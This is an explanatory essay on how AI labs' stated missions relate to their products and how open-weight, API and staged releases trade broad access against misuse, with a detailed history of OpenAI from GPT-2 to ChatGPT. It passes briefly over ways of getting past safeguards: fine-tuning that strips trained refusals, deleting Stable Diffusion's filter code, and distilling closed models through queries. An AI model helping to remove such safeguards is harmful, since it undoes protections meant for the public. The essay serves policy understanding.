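# AI labs' missions and their products: broad access, openness and the risk of misuse

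## What AI labs promise and how they give access to their models

AI labs are the organisations that train the largest artificial intelligence models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The best-known labs say they do this work for the good of humanity, and they fund it with investors' money and by selling access to the models. This raises two questions that people often confuse. The first is whether selling products helps a lab do what it promised or leads it away from its mission. The second is how many people should have a model's capabilities, and on what terms, when some of them will use those capabilities to do harm. A lab can answer one question well and the other badly. Even a charity with nothing to sell would have to decide whether to publish a model that can break into computers.

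### Three missions and the law behind them

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, says its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity". It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Anthropic, which makes Claude, gives its purpose in *Making AI systems you can rely on* as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's "long-term benefit". Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, wants to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity" (quoted in Lévesque (2026), *Public Good or Private Gain?*).

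The three statements are nearly interchangeable. They name the same beneficiary, and none of them mentions a product or a way to tell whether the lab has succeeded. The wording can also change. Willison (2026), a software developer who looked through Anthropic's incorporation papers, found that in the 2021 version the company promised the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Fortune (2026) reported that the management scholar Alnoor Ebrahim objects that neither OpenAI's foundation nor its company explicitly mentions safety in its mission, which makes it hard to hold their boards to it.

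Google DeepMind belongs to an ordinary for-profit corporation. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's operating company, which a nonprofit foundation controls. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter also names a public benefit. Under Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests against that benefit and the interests of the people whom the company materially affects. The test is lenient, because a director passes it with any informed and disinterested decision, unless it is one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The company must report to its stockholders on the benefit at least every two years. Only stockholders can sue over the balance, so other members of the public have no claim under this statute. The stockholders who sue must together own at least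 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less.

OpenAI's *Our structure* says that its corporate form obliges the company to advance its mission, so that mission and commercial success "advance together". Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* makes a more modest claim, that the law lets directors weigh the public interest but makes them answerable only to stockholders. Anthropic therefore created a trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, to choose a growing share of its board. Anthropic's description of enforcement is closer to the statute. Both labs hold that commerce and mission mostly align, but Lévesque thinks that all three companies, whatever their form, end up settling conflicts "in favor of financial interest". The statute doesn't settle which view is right, because a board that favors revenue and a board that favors caution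 can both comply with it.

The question of how widely to share a capability also stems from the labs' missions. In a single sentence, OpenAI commits itself to having AGI "used for the benefit of all" and to avoiding uses that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power". Giving everyone access to a model serves the first aim but also helps some people do harm, while withholding it leaves a great deal of power with whoever holds it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that some models might enable acute misuse if anyone could download them, while making others unavailable for download might hinder open science or concentrate power.

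### Weights, APIs and what sits between them

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, set during training. Anyone with the file and powerful enough computers can run the model and alter it. An open-weight model is one whose file anyone may download. A closed model is available only through its provider's service or a licensed partner's.

Most customers of a closed model use it through an application programming interface (API). Their software sends a request over the internet to the provider's computers, which run the model and return an answer. The provider can therefore check requests and answers, for example with a safety classifier, a separate model that blocks any request or draft answer it classifies as dangerous. Classifiers and simpler filters sometimes block harmless requests. According to *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023),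 OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 refused a request for an image of Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat. Filters also need to be hard for users to remove. People could run the image model Stable Diffusion on their own computers, and in early versions they could disable its safety filter by deleting a few lines of code.

Fine-tuning is further training that changes how an existing model behaves. A law firm might fine-tune a model on its own contracts. The same process can remove the refusals that a developer trained into the model, and a small number of harmful examples is enough, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken the safeguards unintentionally.

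Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Labs distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. For example, some distilled versions of R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, could run on a personal computer. An outsider can also distil a closed model, without seeing its weights, by sending it many requests and training another model to imitate the answers.

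### Levels of access

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gives the name "structured access" to letting people use a model without giving them a copy. Shevlane's early example was OpenAI's paid API for its language model GPT-3. Shevlane argues that software, such as a file of model weights, is both information that people can copy and share and a tool that they can use. A provider can therefore let people use a model in certain ways without giving them its weights.

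Publishing only part of an AI system is a poor way to prevent misuse, because no partial release allows only the good uses. Microsoft researchers ran into this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose answers were often offensive. They published the model without the final piece of code, which makes it produce text. Users either couldn't get any text from the model or found replacement code online and could use it fully.

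Shevlane divides the controls in structured access into two groups. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what. A developer who does not want a model making medical diagnoses can remove medical text from the training data or turn away customers who want diagnoses. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from getting around the use controls by altering the model or building their own copy. A developer who publishes the weights gives up most of the modification and reproduction controls, and users can then remove the use controls.

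Access comes in degrees, and what the provider keeps differs at each.

| Level of access | What the provider can see | What the provider can change | What the provider can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased: only the lab's staff use the model | All use | Everything | Nothing is outside, unless someone steals the weights |
| Vetted partners: chosen outsiders use it through a controlled channel | Who the partners are, what they ask and what they get | The model, its safeguards and the list of partners | Any partner's access |
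| Public API: anyone who meets the terms can sign up | Requests and answers, account by account, but little of what happens to the answers later | The model, classifiers, rules and usage limits, for everyone at once | An account, a single ability or the whole model, but no answer already given |
| Hosted fine-tuning: customers retrain a version that stays on the provider's computers | The same, plus the training examples that customers submit | The same, plus which modifications to allow | The customer's version as well as the account |
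| Downloadable weights: anyone can keep a copy | Nothing that people run on their own machines; some public traces, such as altered versions on hosting sites | Future versions only, which users may ignore | The official download, but no copy already made |

In practice, some cases don't fit neatly into one row. Giving vetted users a model, or abilities of a model, that others do not get is usually called trusted access. If a vetted partner receives the weights and not just a login, they can pass them on, so the provider's position is then closer to the bottom row. Hosted fine-tuning can override a closed model's safeguards even though the user never receives the weights. When another company offers an open-weight model through its own API, that company can monitor and block users, while the original developer cannot. A secret model's weights can also be stolen. Bengio, Clare and colleagues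 (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, knew of no confirmed public case of stolen weights as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the best-equipped attackers.

A lab can move a model down the table whenever it likes, but once it has published the weights, it can't take them back. This matters in any argument over open weights, including the public dispute of 2026. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, as Tse and colleagues describe. Vetted security partners tested it first, wider access and an API followed, and the company published the full weights once its safety evaluations were complete.

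How openly a lab releases a model does not determine who can use it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes release, which makes a component available, from access, which depends on whether people have what they need to use it. Access covers resources, technical usability and utility, which includes features such as the languages a model handles well. Its figures from early 2025 compare two models. Anyone could download Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, but running it took at least eight specialised chips at about $25,000 each, or $200,000 before the cost of servers. Anthropic's closed Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $3 per million tokens (word fragments) that a customer sent in, which made it more accessible to a small firm. A good interface also widens access, including for malicious people with few technical skills.

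High running costs also prevent less misuse than one might expect. Tse and colleagues point out that one well-equipped team can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model and publish the result, which can then be used by people who could never have removed the safeguards themselves.

"Democratization", which OpenAI (2026) lists first among its principles, is similarly ambiguous. Shevlane distinguishes letting many people use a technology from giving them a collective say over its design and use. Downloadable weights let each user do as they like with the model but give no one power over what others do with it.

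### Marginal risk and the offence–defence balance

Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and other tools. If a new open-weight model only offers abilities that people can already get cheaply and easily, its marginal risk is close to zero, even if those abilities look alarming on their own.

A comparison of the risks from an open-weight model and a closed rival should assess the open-weight model as a skilled adversary could make it through fine-tuning, rather than as the developer released it. The closed model should be assessed with its safeguards running, since that is how people can get it. Two models with equal scores on a test of dangerous knowledge may therefore add quite different amounts of risk.

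The measure also has a weakness, as Bengio and colleagues note, because small increases add up over time. Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If ten successive releases each raise the likelihood of some harm by 5 percent, together they raise it by 63 percent, though each increase looks small on its own.

The offence–defence balance is the relative advantage of attackers and defenders, and it can shift when a capability becomes widely available. For example, an attacker can use a tool that finds software flaws to break in, while the software's owner can use the same tool, with much the same instructions, to find and repair them. This makes flaw-finding a dual-use capability, meaning that it serves both protective and harmful ends. Anderljung and Hazell observe that defenders could eventually become invulnerable if programmers could write code with no flaws. Until then,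 much depends on speed, because an attacker can use a flaw as soon as it is discovered, while the defender benefits only when the repair reaches the machines that need it. The balance can also differ between fields, so a finding about software is weak evidence about, for example, toxic chemicals.

### The trade-off between misuse and legitimate use

Anderljung and Hazell define misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", which leaves out accidents. Nearly every measure against misuse also gets in the way of legitimate users, and they call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. To judge a restriction, they multiply two ratios:

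value ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

targetedness ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses caught by mistake) × (average effect on misuses ÷ average effect on uses)

The product equals the harm the restriction prevents divided by the legitimate value it destroys. If the product is above 1, the restriction does more good than damage.

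Suppose that the flaw-finding tool gets 10,000 requests a month, 9,900 from defenders and 100 from attackers, and that an attack does 50 times as much harm as a defensive use does good. The value ratio is then about 0.5, which means that the tool does about twice as much good as harm without any safeguard. If the provider adds a classifier that blocks 90 percent of the attackers' requests and 5 percent of the defenders', the targetedness ratio is 18. The product of the two ratios is about 9, so the case for the classifier is strong because it prevents about nine times as much harm as good.

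But attackers and defenders ask for nearly the same thing. In Anderljung and Hazell's example, someone who asks for the most effective ways to hack a particular network may be a criminal or a security professional checking that network, and the wording doesn't show which. If the classifier can catch 90 percent of attackers only by also blocking 60 percent of defenders, the product drops to about 0.76, and the restriction does more harm than it prevents.

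A provider can try to sort people without relying on a single request, for instance by monitoring an account over many requests or checking who the customer is. The benefit of blocking also depends on whether attackers can get help elsewhere. If half of the attackers the more precise classifier blocks can get the same help from another model, the classifier prevents half as much harm and the product falls from 9 to 4.5, while the defenders it blocks by mistake are no better off.

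## OpenAI's move from open research to a paid API, 2015–2022

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit that planned to give its research away. By June 2020 it was charging for access to a language model and not releasing the weights. Its leaders said throughout that they wanted everyone to benefit from AI, but their view of how much of the technology people needed to have themselves changed. Private emails show, however, that some of them expected this change almost from the start.

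### Sharing as a form of protection

In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) said it would work for humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers and code, and would share any patents with the world. Donors, including its co-chairs Elon Musk and Sam Altman, pledged $1 billion.

The founders wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), posted for the Future of Life Institute, and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) both reproduce this wording, which allowed the founders to withhold what they could not share safely. The sentence on OpenAI's website now omits "safely".

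Part of the motive was to get ahead of Google, which already owned DeepMind. In a May 2015 email reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman told Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Altman suggested a structure in which the technology "belongs to the world".

When OpenAI launched, Musk and Altman told the journalist Steven Levy that distributing AI widely was a defence against its misuse. Scott Alexander reprinted part of the interview in his Slate Star Codex post *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). Levy asked whether a "Dr. Evil" could use what OpenAI gave away. Altman answered that many AIs would stop the occasional bad actor, just as most humans are good and together contain the bad ones. He was more afraid of a single AI vastly more powerful than any other, because nothing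 could counteract it if it went wrong or Dr. Evil got hold of it.

Besides people's good nature, this argument assumes that the many AIs are roughly equal in power, because otherwise the strongest one would win anyway. It also assumes that owners control their AIs and can stop an attack, not just retaliate. OpenAI's early critics challenged all of these assumptions.

### The first critics

Alexander's essay was mainly about control. It replaced Dr. Evil with a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI until sure of it, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral is faster because he skips the tests, so Dr. Good can only win by having better researchers. Dr. Good loses that advantage by publishing everything. The most careless developer then sets the pace for everyone, because Dr. Amoral can download the plans and switch the machine on without testing it.

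Dr. Amoral means no harm, so the disaster would be an accident, not misuse. But the same reasoning applies to misuse. If a published capability is dangerous enough, having mostly decent users doesn't help much unless they can stop the others.

Alexander accepted that OpenAI's plan made sense if AI improved slowly and was easy to control, but worried about a "hard takeoff", a leap from weak to superhuman AI too quick for a balance between many AIs to form. Much of the disagreement was about how dangerous an overly powerful AI company would be. Alexander thought competitors and governments could deal with one, much as they had dealt with Microsoft, while OpenAI's founders found such a company far more frightening. Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, took the founders' side and called for open-source AI as part of a campaign to turn public opinion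 against secret, large-scale AI projects.

On 2 January 2016 Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, sent Musk a link to the essay and wrote that OpenAI's approach might be "actually very dangerous". The exchange later became evidence in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces it. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, told Musk that it would make sense to become less open as the lab got closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but that "it's totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied "Yup".

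That was three weeks after Altman had told Levy that any work OpenAI did would be available to everyone.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016) that "openness" covers several policies that a lab can adopt separately. A lab can be open about its source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities or goals, and each kind of openness has different effects.

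The effects of openness also change over time. In the short run, sharing code and algorithms has few drawbacks and lets more people use them. Over a longer period the effect on progress is less certain, since a company that can't profit from its ideas may spend less on finding new ones, but Bostrom still expected openness to do more good than harm. The serious problems come later, when several developers are close to building AI that surpasses humans. If they all have the same algorithms, none of them has much of a lead. A developer that needs six more months to make an otherwise finished AI controllable can take that time if its rivals are two years behind, but if they are only two weeks behind, it may have to choose between safety and its lead. It may face the same choice over a safety measure that makes the AI run a hundred times slower.

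Bostrom was also sceptical that many AIs would keep each other in check. The existence of many competing humans did little to protect other hominid species. AIs built from the same published code might all have the same flaw. His argument that attack may be easier than defence most directly answers Altman's claim that the good majority would contain Dr. Evil. If anyone with the right technology can cheaply engineer a destructive microbe and nobody can afford to protect against it, each additional person with the technology makes a release more likely.

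Even the effect on concentration of power is uncertain, and Bostrom illustrated part of the reason with a deliberately simple model. Suppose building the AI takes *k* key ideas, and each researcher comes up with any given idea at a rate of *r* per year. After *y* years, the probability of having had a given idea is p = 1 − e^(−ry) for a lone researcher and q = 1 − e^(−rny) for a group of *n* researchers. If everyone works in secret, each competitor must come up with all *k* ideas itself, so the group is (q/p)^k times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher.

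With r = 0.1, ten researchers and one year, q/p is about 6.6, so if the AI takes five ideas, the group is about 13,000 times as likely to build it. If everyone publishes and only the last idea is missing, the group is only 6.6 times as likely. Openness gives small teams a real chance, which is welcome to people who fear Google but alarming to those who fear the small teams. But if computing power is scarce and ideas are not, rich organisations lead regardless of what anyone publishes.

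Bostrom recommended sharing safety techniques almost without reservation. He also favored openness about goals, because competitors who expect to gain from each other's success have less reason to cut corners. He thought openness about capabilities would help society prepare but might make the race worse. A lab could publish its code and science while advanced AI was far off and stop when it came near, which is essentially what Sutskever had proposed to Musk. But Bostrom noted that a lab keeping the option of closing later can't credibly promise to share the benefits of advanced AI, and that promise was one of the main reasons for openness.

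### Less publishing, on safety grounds

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI wrote that it published most of its AI research but expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce this in future. It also expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important. In Bostrom's terms, OpenAI planned to be less open about science and code and more open about safety.

In its Charter, OpenAI gave only safety and security as reasons for publishing less. By 2023 it was also citing competition. In a passage that Futurism quoted from the technical report for its language model GPT-4, OpenAI said it was withholding the model's size and training method because of "the competitive landscape and the safety implications".

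Some of OpenAI's supporters had never understood "open" to mean open source. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and an early donor, publicly interpreted the word much as Sutskever had in private. Hoffman wrote in *OpenAI and AI Futures* that OpenAI was "not about open source development" but about "open benefit to humanity". He liked that a nonprofit could spend as much as it saw fit on safety "with no worries about revenue over cost models", an advantage that didn't last long.

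In April 2018 Jack Clark, OpenAI's strategy and communications director, explained the case for restraint to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. Clark (2018) argued in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* that traditional controls don't suit AI because software spreads easily and runs on ordinary hardware. He said the field needed a norm that developers "think twice before releasing something that can be trivially repurposed for negative uses". OpenAI had a chance to apply this norm ten months later.

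### GPT-2 and the staged release of 2019

GPT-2 was a language model trained on the text of 8 million web pages to predict the next word. Given an opening line, it could carry on for several paragraphs, but the results were unreliable. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), about half its attempts were reasonable on topics common in the training data, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. OpenAI still feared that people would use it to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate spam, abusive posts and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money).

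The full GPT-2 model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. In February 2019 OpenAI published a version less than a tenth of that size and withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the data. It called this an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. It knew that other researchers could build the same model, but it wanted to limit who would do so first and give the field time to discuss what to do.

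Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, reported that academics who worked on language had reacted mostly negatively, with complaints that GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI was holding it back for publicity. Packt Hub collected similar tweets. Anima Anandkumar, a machine learning researcher, called the decision the "opposite of open". Mark Riedl, another AI researcher, observed that withholding the model made it seem more impressive and stopped others from replicating the work. The complaint about replication is stronger, because outsiders who can't run a model can't easily check how dangerous it is. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, published in The Gradient, supported withholding it, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to generate and that labs had to consider misuse before releasing anything.

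In February OpenAI had promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May it announced a "staged release", in which it would publish larger and larger versions and study the effects of each. MIT Technology Review described this as a revision of OpenAI's stance, but OpenAI's own report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), presents the staged release as the approach from February onwards.

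| Month in 2019 | Largest version anyone could download | What OpenAI reported at the time |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Concern that people would misuse the larger versions |
| May | 355 million | Many others could already train a model about this good |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion (the full model) | Minimal evidence of misuse |

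OpenAI used the nine months for research. It gave four universities early access to the larger models under a legal agreement or through a secure interface. At Cornell, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain had GPT-2 continue a *New York Times* article, picked out the most readable results and asked people whether they found them credible. About 66 percent of responses rated the 355-million-parameter version's text credible. For the two larger versions, around 75 percent did, statistically similar to the result for real *Times* articles. A team at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing and found that it picked up each ideology fairly quickly.

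Solaiman and colleagues' best detector of machine-written text was about 95 percent accurate on text from the full model, but OpenAI thought a practical system would need at least 99.9 percent accuracy. For example, if a model wrote 10,000 of a million posts on a website, a detector with 95 percent accuracy on both human and machine text would catch 9,500 of them but also flag 49,500 posts by humans.

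OpenAI also looked for actual misuse. Solaiman and colleagues divided potential abusers into people with few skills, people who could program a tool such as a spam bot, and well-funded groups such as state-sponsored hackers. They watched websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate. Some people there talked about misusing GPT-2, but they showed little technical understanding, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. The team found no direct misuse, no large-scale sharing of malicious code and only a few explicit plans for misuse. This is decent evidence about amateurs but fairly weak evidence about governments, as the team acknowledged. Skilled groups don't plan in public forums, and OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with the model.

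By November, withholding the full GPT-2 model made little sense. Students at Brown University had already published a similar model, partly to show that they could, and Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had replicated GPT-2 but decided not to publish his version. The staged release could delay access to the full model by some months, but it could not stop a determined group from replicating it.

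In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) calls the fear "obviously in retrospect" a "misplaced worry", but adds that it led OpenAI to iterative deployment, "one of the most important things we've figured out". The monitoring, though limited, supports his view that the fear was misplaced. That doesn't mean caution was unreasonable in February 2019, when nobody had that evidence, and the resulting delay was nine months.

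Iterative deployment means releasing increasingly capable systems step by step, so that the lab can learn from how people use them and society has time to adjust. OpenAI argues that no amount of laboratory testing can predict everything people will do with a model. If the August version of GPT-2 had turned out to be harmful, OpenAI could have withheld the November version, but it couldn't have recalled the copies people already had. An API would solve this problem by letting OpenAI cut off access to a model after releasing it.

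### Why OpenAI chose an API

By then OpenAI also needed money. In a statement about Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI (2024) said that despite the $1 billion pledge, the nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. In 2017 its leaders had estimated how much computing power AGI might take and concluded that they would need billions of dollars a year. If they were right, computing power was the scarce ingredient in Bostrom's sense, and publishing ideas would do little to stop the richest companies from leading.

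OpenAI says that in March 2019 it announced a "capped-profit" company within the nonprofit, which limited what investors could earn. Microsoft invested $1 billion at around the same time. OpenAI's first product, an API for models from the GPT-3 family, followed on 11 June 2020. The largest of these models had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. The models continued whatever text a customer sent. Customers could often show a model what to do by including a few examples in the request, so they didn't need to know any machine learning.

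Vanian (2020), in *Buzzy research lab OpenAI debuts first product*, named early testers including the legal technology firm Casetext, Reddit and Latitude, which made the text adventure game AI Dungeon. Vanian noted that AI researchers might see the product as "selling out". Altman answered with a line from Walt Disney about making money to make more movies, and said that OpenAI probably couldn't succeed in its mission without doing things like this.

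OpenAI could have published the weights of GPT-3, as it eventually did with GPT-2. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access instead:

1. Revenue from the API would help to pay for research, safety and policy work.
2. The models were so large that few organisations apart from big companies could run them, so an API would make them more accessible to smaller businesses.
3. OpenAI could respond to misuse more easily, because it could adjust or withdraw access.

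The point about smaller businesses is a good argument for offering an API, but not for keeping the weights secret. OpenAI could have offered the API and released the weights too, and small firms would have been no worse off. They might have been better off, since other companies could have hosted the model and competed on price. That competition would have cut into OpenAI's revenue, and OpenAI would have had no say over whom the other hosts served. The case for keeping the weights secret therefore depends on revenue and the risk of misuse.

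Those two reasons can also conflict, because a company that depends on revenue from its API wants more customers and fewer obstacles to signing them up, but preventing misuse requires turning some away. In 2020 OpenAI dealt with this by starting with few customers and approving each application of the model individually.

### How the production review worked

A developer first had to request access to the private beta, a trial for customers that OpenAI selected. Once in, the developer could build an application but couldn't launch it until it had passed a "production review". As OpenAI described the process in September 2020, the reviewers asked questions such as these:

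- Is this a type of use that OpenAI currently supports?
- How open-ended is the application?
- How risky is it?
- How does the developer plan to deal with misuse?
- Who will use it?

An application's risk depended heavily on how open-ended it was. A tool that lets anyone generate large amounts of any text is easy to turn to spam or propaganda, while one that only summarises a firm's own customer complaints offers far fewer opportunities for misuse. Developers could make a riskier idea safer by having a person check the output, restricting who could use the tool or what topics it covered, filtering its content, limiting the length of requests and answers, or monitoring use.

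Even after approving an application, OpenAI cut it off if it caused, or was intended to cause, physical, emotional or psychological harm. Its examples were harassment, intentional deception, radicalisation, spam and astroturfing (faking grassroots support for a cause). OpenAI could also cut off a well-meaning developer's application for having too few guardrails against misuse by its users, which gave developers a reason to police their users.

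With GPT-2, OpenAI had to make one decision about everyone. Now it could say yes to Casetext and no to a spammer, and it could change its mind later. But a public API was what Solaiman and colleagues had worried about seven months earlier. They had written that GPT-2 still needed a lot of human oversight to produce convincing messages, that this gave people an incentive to build a public API for generating text at scale, and that such easy-to-use tools could enable misuse by unskilled people. OpenAI was betting that its review would let in small firms and keep out spammers.

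### What two years of use taught OpenAI

OpenAI's main finding in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (March 2022) was that misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most. Its rules and detection systems had focused on dangers it knew from research, such as misleading political content and malware that its programming model, Codex, might help to write. It went on to stop "hundreds of actors" trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including promoting dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies.

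OpenAI limited how much text the model could produce at a time because past influence operations had used long misleading articles written by people. In a pilot study of longer outputs, it then found that the limits, which inconvenienced novelists, had little effect on violations of its policies. OpenAI came to think that short posts that amplify misleading content or increase engagement with it might be the greater risk.

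OpenAI also admitted that it had been slow to deal with certain kinds of misuse because it had no clear policy on them. It said it had filtered toxic material from GPT-3's training data less aggressively than it otherwise might have, because it originally thought of the model as an internal research project. Academic tests of model safety often didn't match the problems OpenAI saw in practice, so it began to build its own tests and classifiers.

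OpenAI ended the waiting list for its API, saying it had become better at detecting and responding to misuse. People in supported countries could now sign up and get access quickly. The company still reviewed particular uses and limited volume, but it relied less on choosing customers in advance and more on catching the bad ones afterwards. This approach costs less and is fairer to honest users, who no longer have to wait for permission, but it allows some harm to happen before anyone steps in.

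It is hard to say how well the system worked. The "hundreds of actors" are only the people OpenAI caught. OpenAI didn't say how many customers it had or how many abusers it had missed, and it was still exploring ways to share statistics on safety incidents. There is also no comparison with a GPT-3 whose weights anyone could download. The review does show that OpenAI learned things from customers that it had failed to predict, which supports the central idea of iterative deployment.

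OpenAI also found encouraging signs that safety work could help sales. Developers overwhelmingly preferred its InstructGPT models, versions of GPT-3 fine-tuned to follow users' intentions, which it had developed for safety research and not to make money. Limits on the rate of requests, introduced to prevent spam, also helped customers control their costs. But OpenAI warned that safety and profit would sometimes conflict. More powerful models will often take longer to evaluate, which delays profits, and a customer may want something that is bad for everyone else, such as fully automated copywriting that fills the internet with junk. OpenAI promised to invest in safety even where it hurt the business.

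### Is renting a model the same as sharing it?

Critics objected that OpenAI had abandoned its founding promise. In a lawsuit quoted by Fortune (2024), Musk accused OpenAI of having become a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft. His accusation is hard to reconcile with his earlier reply of "Yup" to Sutskever, but the critics' objection doesn't depend on whether Musk was consistent.

In comments to a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) listed benefits of open weights: academics can study a model's inner workings, and people can run it on their own devices and modify it to suit their purposes. An API customer depends on the provider for all of this. This was already a problem for researchers by September 2020, when OpenAI had tens of thousands of applicants for its academic access programme but was starting with very few. The company decided who could study its model, and it gave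 priority to work on fairness and representation.

OpenAI replied that its mission had never meant open-sourcing AGI. It said it was serving the mission by making useful tools widely available, including a free version that hundreds of millions of people used every day. The weights of GPT-3 would have been useless to nearly all of them. Control over access had also helped OpenAI and Microsoft disrupt several state-backed hacking groups that were using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI noted that if those groups had had the weights, they could have run the models on their own computers without ever coming to its attention.

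Of Shevlane's two senses of democratisation, the reply supports only the first, that many people can use AI, and not the second, that they have a say over it. In 2015 Altman hoped that many independent AIs would contain the occasional bad actor and keep any one organisation from becoming too powerful. With an API, a single company contains the bad actors, and everyone else has to trust that company. This may well be safer, but it is close to the opposite of the original argument, and Bostrom had already explained why a lab that is free to stop sharing can't guarantee that it will continue. OpenAI never gave up open weights entirely. It published the weights of its speech recognition model Whisper, for example, and later released open-weight language models again.

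### Three claims that later events can test

OpenAI's reasons for choosing an API were also predictions, and they could turn out to be wrong.

The prediction about revenue is that sales will pay for research and safety work without distorting decisions about what to release. Rising income alone can't confirm this. A lab holding back a model it could have sold would support the prediction, while evidence against it would include a lab launching a model before finishing its safety tests because a competitor was about to launch one.

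One prediction is that a paid API gives more people access to AI than published weights would. This was plausible in 2020, when few organisations could run a model of GPT-3's size. It becomes less plausible if capable models become small enough to run on an ordinary computer, or if independent companies host open-weight models for less than the labs charge.

The prediction about misuse is the most demanding, because to prevent harm a provider has to notice misuse in time, keep the user from returning under another name, and avoid blocking too many honest customers. In 2020 OpenAI hardly had to worry that abusers would switch to another model, because its own was, as it later wrote, "much more capable than any previous language model". That risk is greater for a lab whose competitors publish the weights of comparable models.

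## OpenAI as a mass-market company, 2022–2026

Before launching ChatGPT in November 2022, OpenAI sold its language models mainly to developers. ChatGPT let the public use one for free. *How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, reports that about a tenth of the world's adults had adopted it by July 2025. In 2020 OpenAI had defended selling access as a way to pay for research, reach small firms and control misuse. Its leaders now go further and say that getting AI to everyone is most of what the mission requires.

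### Why OpenAI treats products as the mission

In his principles of April 2026, Altman contrasts a future in which a few companies use and control superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, with one in which people in general share that power. He prefers the second and concludes that OpenAI should put "truly general AI in the hands of as many people as possible". Hardly anyone can use a research paper, so broad access requires products that are cheap and easy to use. On this view, ChatGPT would serve the mission even if it earned nothing.

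Two months later, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, turned the principles into a plan in *Built for broad benefit* (2026). They divide OpenAI's history into a research phase, a phase as "a product company" and a third phase, just beginning, in which the main task is to make advanced AI abundant and affordable. They compare advanced AI to electricity, which first brought a rural American town light and water pumps and later helped add about 23 years to the average lifespan. One of their goals is to give everyone on Earth "a personal AGI".

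They also argue that wide use should make AI safer, because society adapts to each generation of models by using it. Cars became broadly beneficial only after people added seat belts, traffic laws, driving licences and crash tests. If a lab worked in secret for ten years and then released everything at once, society would have no time to develop similar safeguards.

A car crash, though, kills only a handful of people, and engineers can make the next car safer. If a model helped someone create a new pathogen, the first accident might be too large to learn from. Altman raises the pathogen case himself. He wants society to prepare defences that work against any pathogen, and he can imagine times when OpenAI will have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience". He and Pachocki also want an international organisation that could slow the development of the most advanced AI. Their argument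 therefore supports wide release as the default, with exceptions for abilities that society can't adapt to in time, but they give no rule for recognising those abilities.

The argument that access gives people power is weaker. A household can have electric light without having any say over the power company. *OpenAI just changed its principles* (Desmarais, 2026) quotes a blog post in which Altman compared AGI to a "ring of power" and wrote that the solution was to share the technology broadly, "for no one to have the ring". But a company that runs everybody's AI on its own computers still has something like the ring. Altman accepts that democratic processes should settle key decisions about AI, but neither he nor Pachocki describes a way for ChatGPT's users to overrule OpenAI.

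### Who uses ChatGPT, and what for

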